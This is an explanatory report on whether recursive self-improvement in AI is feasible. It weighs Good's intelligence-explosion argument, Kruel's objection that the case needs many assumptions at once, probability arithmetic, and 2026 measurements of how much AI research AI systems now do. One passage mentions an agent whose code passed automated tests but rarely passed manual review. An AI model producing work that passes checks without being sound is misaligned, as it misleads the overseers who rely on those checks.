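# Whether recursive self-improvement in AI is feasible, and the assumptions it requires

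## What recursive self-improvement means and what is in doubt

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next ones. People may still do part of the work, even most of it. The idea goes back to the early 1960s, and AI companies now plan for it openly. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). AI systems already help with AI research. People disagree about how much progress that help can produce, and both sides often use the same words for claims of very different strength.

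### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded from this that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

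In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the potential of a human baby to cost many times more, but a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach this machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In 1965 Good similarly guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Both remarks assume that intelligence above the human level is not much harder to reach than human intelligence, and Good had little evidence for that.

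Good explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than ever before in any science, which is dramatic but finite. Good guessed a date of 1978 in the 1962 essay, and later thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*. The missed dates count against Good's sense of timing but are weak evidence about the inference itself.

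The word "unquestionably" is the weak point of the inference. A machine that designs machines better than we do can, by definition, make an improvement, but it doesn't follow that the next improvement will be as easy.

Suppose a machine needs one month to find a design that is 10% better at designing. If each further 10% takes 20% more work than the last, the improved machine needs about 1.09 months for the next round (1.2 divided by 1.1), and every later round takes 9% longer than the one before. After ten rounds the machines are 2.6 times as good as the first, and a further 10% takes them 2.4 months. Each machine has designed a better one, as Good said, but progress has slowed. If each further 10% instead takes only 5% more work than the last, each round is about 4.5% shorter than the previous one, and all the rounds together take no more than 22 months, however many there are. In this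 model, the machines improve without limit within two years. The two cases differ only in how much more work each improvement takes than the last, which Good never estimated.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to make the same point against Good. The explosion may not follow, either because ideas become harder to find or because the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input that better machines do not supply. Good had considered part of this in the 1962 essay, which allows for a ceiling on machine intelligence, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor of the volume was less confident and added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

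### One round of the loop

Good could not say what the designing would consist of, but today it is possible to follow a single round. A researcher or an AI system suspects, for example, that a different way of filtering the training text would give a better model. A person or, increasingly, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own) turns the idea into code. The team then trains two small models, one with the new filter and one without, and compares them. Since an effect in a small model may vanish in a large one, the team tests promising changes in bigger trials and combines those that still work in the main training run, which produces the new model. Testers measure what it can do and whether it behaves safely. The loop closes if the company gives the model to its researchers and they find the next improvement sooner because of it.

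OpenAI describes its own research in much the same way and stresses that a failure in any step can hold up the whole loop. Joe Kwon, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho have classified more than 60 tasks in frontier AI research, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI used this taxonomy to sort its agents' work, which ranges from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. The agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it.

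AI's help with AI development is uneven in other ways too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of those checks but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, people still choose most of the goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean), and reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals in both.

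Training a new model is only one way for AI to improve itself. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists others: AI systems could help to design chips or improve how they are made, fine-tune their own weights (the numbers set during training), or rewrite their harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. These improvements take very different amounts of time. A new harness can be in use within days, while a new generation of chips takes years.

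### Compute, efficiency and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power, or compute, it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new method lets 250 chips do what used to take 1,000 chips in the same time, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

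The loop uses compute in three ways. In the text filter example, the two small trial models use experimental compute, the main run uses training compute, and the coding agent that wrote the filter uses inference compute, which is the compute needed to run a finished model. All three can draw on the same stock of chips, so more of one may mean less of another. The main training run is the most visible use and can be the smallest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%.

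Complements are inputs that need each other, so the scarce one limits the result. A laboratory might have staff who can design 100 experiments a week and chips that can run 100. If AI systems then design 1,000 a week, the laboratory can still run only 100. It may gain something by picking the best 100, but far less than a tenfold speed-up. One of the main disagreements between optimists and sceptics is how strongly research ideas and experimental compute complement each other.

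Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more improvements a year, the elasticity of improvements with respect to researchers is 0.5. Elasticities along a chain multiply, so they are useful for analyzing a feedback loop. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up the discovery of new improvements by 0.5%. Then 1% more efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4% through better AI.

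### Four claims under one name

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI helping slightly with AI development to automating it fully, including cases where the gains soon taper off. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Evidence for Ord's version does not by itself support Anthropic's. To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues define four terms, each corresponding to a stronger claim than the last.

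| Claim | Meaning | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps AI research (a feedback loop) | Today's systems are an input to the making of tomorrow's | AI is useful in at least some steps |
| AI could do all of it (automatability) | AI alone can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Competence in every step, including the choice of what to work on |
| Progress accelerates by itself (self-sustaining acceleration) | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in researchers, compute or other outside inputs | Gains speed up research by more than further gains get harder, and no scarce input breaks the loop |
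| Capability grows without limit in finite time (intelligence explosion) | The curve of capability becomes vertical at some date | Acceleration continues without end, with no ceiling and no minimum length for a round |

The claim that AI helps improve AI is a modest one. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies feed back into their own improvement in some way, as when engineers use computers to design computers. Automatability is a much stronger condition and includes equal cost, so a system that matches a good researcher at fifty times the price does not meet the definition. A company could have a system that does meet it and still employ people, because of regulation or because the company is slow to change.

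It is tempting to think that full automation settles the matter of acceleration, and Good's argument more or less assumes that it does. The elasticities show what is missing. Hold the number of researchers and the amount of compute fixed. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress in algorithmic efficiency then accelerates by itself if

a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the direct effect of past progress on the pace of new discoveries, b is the elasticity of discovery with respect to AI capability, and c is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The threshold is 1 because growth is a ratio. If efficiency doubles and the flow of new improvements less than doubles, the flow is now smaller relative to what it adds to, and the growth rate falls. Take a = 0.4, and the values 0.5 and 0.8 from the example above for b and c. The sum is 0.8, and growth slows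 down, though it doesn't stop. Raise b to 0.9 and the sum is 1.12, so growth speeds up.

Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition. Even if AI systems did every task, the sum could stay below 1 if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. AI systems that do most tasks could push it above 1 for a while, until the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since early 2025 and is rising. The 9% figure is a rough indication at best, because it relies on Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which are probably too high.

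In some mathematical models, capability grows without limit in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. Those who use such models think the curve may fit reality for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, before growth reaches some limit. A physical ceiling therefore rules out infinite growth but still allows an acceleration that would transform the world. The term "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous, since Good and Ord both use it for very rapid growth that may stay finite.

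### Kruel's objection

The broadest doubt about the strong versions is that they need too many things to be true at once. Alexander Kruel argued this in 2011 and 2012 on the online forum LessWrong, under the name XiXiDu. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), Kruel set out five premises, from the logical possibility of fast self-improvement to the speed at which people develop general AI. Kruel called the case for a sudden take-off "strongly conjunctive", meaning that it holds only if every assumption is true, whereas a disjunctive case needs only one of several routes to work. Kruel concluded that the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, was probably a bad choice for donors.

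Kruel argued against the claim that self-improvement will be fast and therefore dangerous, which is near the bottom of the table. That argument is compatible with the modest claim that AI helps, so proof that coding agents save researchers time does not refute it. Some of the post's premises are dated because Kruel had in mind a single program that rewrites its own algorithms and has to preserve its goals as it does so, whereas the loop of 2026 runs through companies with large staffs and vast numbers of chips. Kruel also suspected that a search, however fast, might find only by chance a level of intelligence as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's, and that suspicion has held up much better.

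This report takes the assumptions in the order in which they could stop the loop. It first explains how to combine them, because several assumptions can each be plausible but unlikely to all hold, and a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely. It then considers whether AI systems can do the research and, if they can, whether each gain leads to a larger one and whether all the necessary parts of the work improve together. Next come the physical constraints, which are how far research can speed up without more computing power and how short a round of improvement can become. Somebody also has to want the next round and be able to pay for it. The chance argument, which draws on the evolutionary history of humans and chimpanzees, comes after these because it could be right even if every other assumption held. Any overall estimate has to come after that argument.

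## Listing the assumptions and combining their probabilities

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel listed five premises that must all be true for an AI to improve itself explosively, which users of LessWrong call "FOOM":

1. Fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome of creating general AI (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities).
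5. People will develop general AI quickly.

Kruel wrote the probability of FOOM as

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

where ∧ means "and", so the right-hand side is the chance that all five premises are true together. Kruel put no numbers on them, and thought that FOOM needs many more premises, for example that each level of intelligence can handle its own complexity.

The last two premises have little to do with feasibility. The premise that self-improvement is the default outcome matters to someone who fears an accident, but a company that builds the loop on purpose doesn't need it to be true. The premise about quick development concerns timing, and one commenter pointed out that FOOM could just as well happen in a thousand years.

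The three premises about possibility overlap. Anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. (The reverse fails: antimatter bombs are physically possible but hopelessly expensive.) The probability that all three hold is therefore simply the probability of economic feasibility. Multiplying three separate guesses counts the same doubt up to three times, and Kruel conceded this when commenters objected. The correct formula makes each factor conditional on the ones before it:

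P(P1) × P(P2 given P1) × P(P3 given P1 and P2)

Someone might assign a probability of 0.99 to recursive self-improvement being logically possible, 0.95 to it being physically possible if it is logically possible, and 0.5 to it being economically feasible if it is physically possible. Multiplying these gives about 0.47, with nearly all of the doubt coming from the economic estimate.

### Whether hard computational problems rule it out

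Some critics think there are mathematical reasons to doubt that recursive self-improvement is possible even in principle. Kruel quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who conceded that even optimal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns in intelligence from more computing power.

The argument draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 60 million billion. There are better methods than checking every trip, but no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. A commenter on Kruel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011) observed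 that circuit design and memory management both involve problems of this kind. An AI that works on its own hardware and software might therefore soon gain very little from further effort.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam that puts a similar idea into numbers. Suppose that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2 in a given time. If each mind then has the same time to build its successor, the successors reach 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and never get past 4. In this calculation, every mind designs its successor from scratch. If each one instead starts from its predecessor's design and does only the extra work, the same square law gives roughly steady growth, without a ceiling or an explosion. The outcome depends on how steeply the difficulty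 rises, and no theorem establishes that it rises with the square.

The general argument from complexity also depends on several assumptions all being true, which Gwern lists. Most tasks that matter must be hard in the technical sense, and hard tasks must be solvable only when they are small. The best agent must be able to solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, solving slightly larger cases must bring only slightly larger rewards, and those larger rewards must make little difference in the long run.

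The weakest premise is that important tasks are hard in the technical sense. The hardness results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and a good approximation is usually enough. In the traveling salesman problem, for example, a tour of 1,904,711 cities was known by 2007 to be within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, according to Gwern. Similarly, an AI can lay out a chip well without proving that its layout is the best possible. Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, so one agent can work a thousand times faster than another even if their running times grow at the same rate as problems get larger.

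Recent mathematics also suggests that AI can help solve particular problems from a class that remains hard in general. Theorem proving is on Gwern's list of hard tasks, and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold had argued that people who push the boundary of hard problems need not fear for their jobs, at least for now. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *AI's assault on the impossible* that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that Claude had helped to produce.

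Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that hard problems limit any AI, however clever. This is a fair point about cryptography, where engineers choose problems because they are hard, but it applies much less to research, where people can change the question or accept a rough answer. It also matters little whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), because approximation still works if P does not equal NP. Most researchers think it does not, but nobody has proved this since the question was posed in 1971, as Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

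*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on LessWrong, makes a more ambitious version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. It suggests that finding a program for general intelligence is itself intractable, and that evolution found ours by luck. Accepting an approximate solution doesn't help if even mediocre designs are extremely rare. But the post also infers that engineers would have to copy the hard part of the human brain to build superhuman AI, and the systems that now help prove famous theorems were not built by copying a brain. Kruel's chance argument makes better use of the idea that evolution was lucky, which doesn't depend on complexity theory.

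### What multiplication does

Recursive self-improvement is fairly clearly possible in principle, so most of the doubt is about the practical assumptions. Suppose there are five independent premises, meaning that learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. If each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all five hold is 0.77. At 0.8 each it is 0.33, and at 0.5 each it is 0.03. Kruel was right at least that someone who thinks every premise is likely may still have to conclude that the whole claim is unlikely. The result is also very sensitive to the probability given to each premise. If one person gives each premise 0.8 and another gives each 0.95, they hardly seem to disagree, but the first person's combined probability is less than half the second's.

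Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that all five premises depend on one unknown fact, such as how much room for improvement current AI methods have left. There is a 50% chance that the room is large, in which case each premise has a probability of 0.95, and a 50% chance that it is small, in which case each has a probability of 0.65. Each premise still has an average probability of 0.8, but the probability that all five are true is the average of 0.77 and 0.12, or 0.44, which is a third higher than if they were independent. Once four premises have turned out true, the fifth has a probability of 0.90, because the first four are evidence that the room is large.

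The total probability is also higher if there is more than one route. If two independent routes each have a probability of 0.33, the probability that at least one works is 0.55. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute made this kind of argument in a draft that Kruel quoted. He compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can also come about in many ways.

Kruel (2011), in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, answered with the example of Mary, who may go to the supermarket because she is hungry, because she is thirsty or because she needs a coffee machine. Any one of these reasons is enough, so her trip looks likely, but she also needs money and the shop has to be open. A commenter called the choice between "disjunctive" and "conjunctive" a false dichotomy, because either form can be logically rewritten as the other. That is correct,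 so the label "conjunctive" doesn't by itself show that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. The requirements that all the routes share set an upper limit on its probability. If they hold with a probability of 0.6, and each of two otherwise independent routes then works with a probability of 0.5, the probability that at least one route succeeds is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45, and adding more routes can't raise it above 0.6.

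AI has this mixed structure. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. If the software loop stalls, the others might still work, though more slowly. But all three need AI that is good at technical work, so the probability that at least one works can be no higher than the probability that such AI is built.

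### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, made the best-known criticism of multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

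Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, blames three errors for such results. People use each stage's initial probability instead of its probability given that the earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other routes to the goal. They also give every stage middling odds because 90% sounds overconfident, so the product approaches zero as the list grows. Yudkowsky warns that the first error is hard to correct even for people who know about it, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one would.

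Gwern showed in a comment on Kruel's post how easily the length of a list of premises can change the combined probability. If people are too cautious to give any premise more than 0.99, a claim with two premises can reach 0.98. If they split each premise into three parts under the same limit, the claim can reach only 0.94. The probability falls much further with ordinary numbers. A premise with a probability of 0.8 drops to 0.51 if someone splits it into three parts and gives each part 0.8. For the total to stay at 0.8, each part must have a probability of about 0.93.

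High odds can mislead in the same way. A commenter on Kruel's 2011 post replaced Kruel's premises with a shorter list: self-improvement is useful for almost any goal, there is huge room for improvement, programmers are building systems with goals, and one of these systems may become capable enough to achieve many of its aims. The commenter gave at least 0.98 to each of the first three, which multiply to 0.94, but gave no number to the last premise, which contains nearly all the difficulty.

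Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages goes too far, because the multiplication rule is a theorem and all three errors are mistakes in applying it. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in a Facebook discussion of the argument that the tournament's top forecasters used staged estimates all the time. One surprising nomination is weak evidence about whether 2% was a bad forecast, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that a low starting figure might not have been crazy. Silver's case is stronger evidence that the odds for the later stages should have risen as Trump passed the earlier ones.

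### A forecast in ten steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) is the most careful use of the method on AI. It is a contest entry by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, with the probability of each step conditional on the steps before it.

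| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
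| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and they tried to avoid the usual errors. They also showed that conditioning can lower a probability as well as raise it. They think that in a world close to general AI, people would build chip factories and power plants faster, but war and heavy regulation would also be more likely.

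None of the early steps is complete, but the first two look much more likely than in 2023. Algorithms that help to prove the Riemann hypothesis are well along the way to doing nearly all human work, though they can't do it yet. The main worry about the step on learning was that many skills take people years of trial and error, one attempt after another. Laboratories have since found that they can train models on vast numbers of attempts at once, at least where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. The worry still applies to skills with slow or vague feedback.

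Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their 16% for running costs by starting from an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed about 10¹⁵, so matching one brain would have taken at least 100,000 chips. Coding agents do skilled work with a tiny fraction of that computing power. They can't do everything a person does, so they don't fully satisfy this step, but their efficiency makes the brain look like a poor guide to the cost.

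Forecasters have moved their estimates earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on forecasts based on computing power, says that even 2043 now feels late for general AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first three steps now deserve 95%, 90% and 50%. The product is still only 4%, because it also includes the robots, the chips and the five possible derailments. Including them all is reasonable for a forecast of AI that does nearly all work by 2043, but far too strict for an estimate of whether recursive self-improvement is feasible. An AI that improves training methods doesn't need a robot body, and a war that delays it by ten years doesn't make it infeasible. Removing the robots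 and the derailments raises the original estimate from 0.4% to 1.8% and the illustrative one from 4% to 20%, so much of the gap between 0.4% and 20% comes from the change of question.

### Who has to prove what

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reaches a sceptical conclusion without multiplying probabilities. He argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that everyone should give the hypothesis a low probability until its proponents supply such evidence.

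Thorstad attacks a very strong claim, that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares such curves with a well-known 1960 model of world population, in which the population becomes infinite by 2026. That model extrapolated from real growth that didn't last.

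Thorstad also thinks the philosophical case for the hypothesis is weak. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing the difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is a single comparison from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and that it provides no evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. This objection is sound, and it applies equally to extrapolations from the last two years of coding agents.

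Weaker claims need less evidence. AI already helps to make better AI, so that claim is no longer extraordinary. The claim that progress could accelerate by itself for a few years and then slow down needs good evidence, but much less than Bostrom's curve does. Thorstad sets aside some weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. Evidence can separately support or undermine each of the paper's other reasons, including bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

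That leaves seven assumptions that feasibility requires. The following sections test them in this order, each supposing that the earlier ones hold. Few of these assumptions would stop all progress if they failed, so the right-hand column lists what could still happen in each case.

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| AI systems can do AI research | People keep the steps that AI cannot do, and the loop runs at their pace |
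| Each gain leads to a larger one | Progress continues but needs ever more outside inputs to keep its speed |
| All the necessary parts improve together | The slowest part sets the pace until someone finds a way around it |
| Research can speed up without more computing power | Progress has to wait for new chips and power plants |
| Each round of improvement can become short | Gains still add up, but over years or decades |
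| Somebody can pay for the next round and wants it | One company or country stops, and another may carry on |
| No necessary step depends on rare luck | AI keeps improving within its present level of intelligence and may never reach the next |

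## Checking whether AI systems can do the research

The first assumption is that AI systems can do enough of the research, well enough, to speed up the overall process. They don't need to do all of it, but even a small share left to humans can severely limit the overall speedup.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work and AI makes 80 of those hours ten times faster. The 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours, which is 3.6 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would still leave the 20 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed five. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster,

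speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

In the example, raising k from 10 to 100 increases the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping k at 10 but extending the gain to 90% of the work increases it more, from 3.6 to 5.3. Time people spend instructing an AI system and checking its output also counts as human work, so a system that needs a lot of checking may save very little time.

This arithmetic treats research as a fixed recipe, in which every project needs the same amount of each kind of work. Real teams can adapt. If code becomes cheap while careful planning stays expensive, they can run more experiments and plan each one less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for a fixed recipe and gets larger as it becomes easier to replace one kind of work with another. If AI labor is unlimited but can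 do only a share s of the tasks, and σ is below 1, a given staff can at most multiply its output by

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

With s at 80% and σ at 0, this gives the same limit of five. Raising σ to 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's calibration, raises the limit to about 62. The limit therefore depends as much on how far a laboratory can rearrange its work as on how many of the tasks AI can do.

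### Counting code and agents

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Research has certainly not become 45 times faster, because coding is only part of the job, AI may write wordier code than people do, and engineers use code for more minor tasks now that it is easy to produce.

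In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a calculation of what an earlier, eightfold rise in Anthropic's code implied. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and σ is 1, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. If coding and other work had to be combined in fixed proportions, output could at most double, but then nobody would have had a use for eight times as much code. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some people at METR disagree with its assumptions. Applied to the 45-fold rise, the same formula gives a factor of 6.7, far above every other estimate, so the additional code is probably worth much less per line. METR (2025) had found an early sign of this problem when it ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the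 automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

OpenAI also counts how long its agents run. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and the October average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But this measure counts time spent on failed attempts the same as time spent on successful ones.

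OpenAI's September report includes a more ordinary but more telling observation about how its researchers get help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance declined in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The agents have apparently taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give each other.

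### Measuring shares of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, the share of AI research and development that AI leads. Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The measure weights each task by the time it would take a person. Its main weakness is that Claude provides some of the ratings.

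Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the writer Benjamin Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That is possible, but the projection assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first 26%, even though companies presumably hand over the easiest tasks first.

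OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks that researchers give them. In October, without anyone stepping in, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are averages across different kinds of work. The agents mostly succeed at checking training runs but mostly fail at writing the code that runs finished models.

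These rates apply only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The rate can double without a better model if researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. The rate can also understate improvement, because people who trust their agents more will give them harder work. In OpenAI's earlier figures, which ran to July, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in those figures needed at least one human intervention.

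How much time October's 46% success rate saves depends on how long it takes to explain the task and check the result. Suppose this takes 15 minutes for a three-hour task, and the researcher has to do the whole task after a failure. The expected time is 0.25 + 0.54 × 3, or 1.87 hours, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. At March's rate of 23%, the researcher works only 1.2 times as fast. If explaining and checking take an hour, delegating at March's rate wastes time (3.3 hours instead of 3), while October's rate still gives a small gain. A modest rise in reliability can therefore make a whole class of tasks worth delegating, which may explain part of the jump in use during 2026.

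### Asking researchers and running trials

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are easy to collect and cover all of their work. In a survey of heavy users at Anthropic, quoted in a LessWrong thread by Wunan, the median estimate was that AI doubled their output. The mean estimate was more than triple, so a few people must have given very high figures. One participant in the thread didn't believe the numbers.

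People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. The best evidence for this is still a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They used models from early 2025, however, and newer data from METR (2026) suggest that later models do speed developers up.

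METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models but struggled to get a representative sample of developers and tasks. Developers now expected so much from AI that they held back some of the tasks on which it would help most, and the most active AI users tended not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. METR (2026) therefore regards the measured gain as a likely lower bound. Such trials need people who are willing to work without AI, and those people become less typical as AI improves.

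Better questions can at least make surveys more informative. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February risk report, but METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, for reasons including its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own survey in May was larger and had separate questions about speed and value. METR (2026) defines value as what the respondent's team or leadership would find valuable, and warns that gains in speed can exceed gains in value when people do extra tasks just because AI does them quickly. For example, someone who makes twenty charts in the time one used to take is twenty times faster, but may have needed only two. Gains in value can also exceed gains in speed, if AI lets someone take on more important work.

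In the autumn, OpenAI asked 101 people a similar question about what they would give up for their agents. The median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, but respondents had to compare AI with something whose value they know.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a probability of 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. According to Tadepalli, the horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to a 40-hour working week in about two to three years.

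METR's time horizon is a weak guide to research ability, partly because few of the tasks behind it involve research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counted 170 tasks in METR's suite, of which 66 take people no more than 30 seconds and only seven are complex AI research tasks of eight hours or more. Most of the others are software tasks. The suite is also running out of difficult tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR could hardly put an upper bound on the model's horizon. METR still had this problem in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

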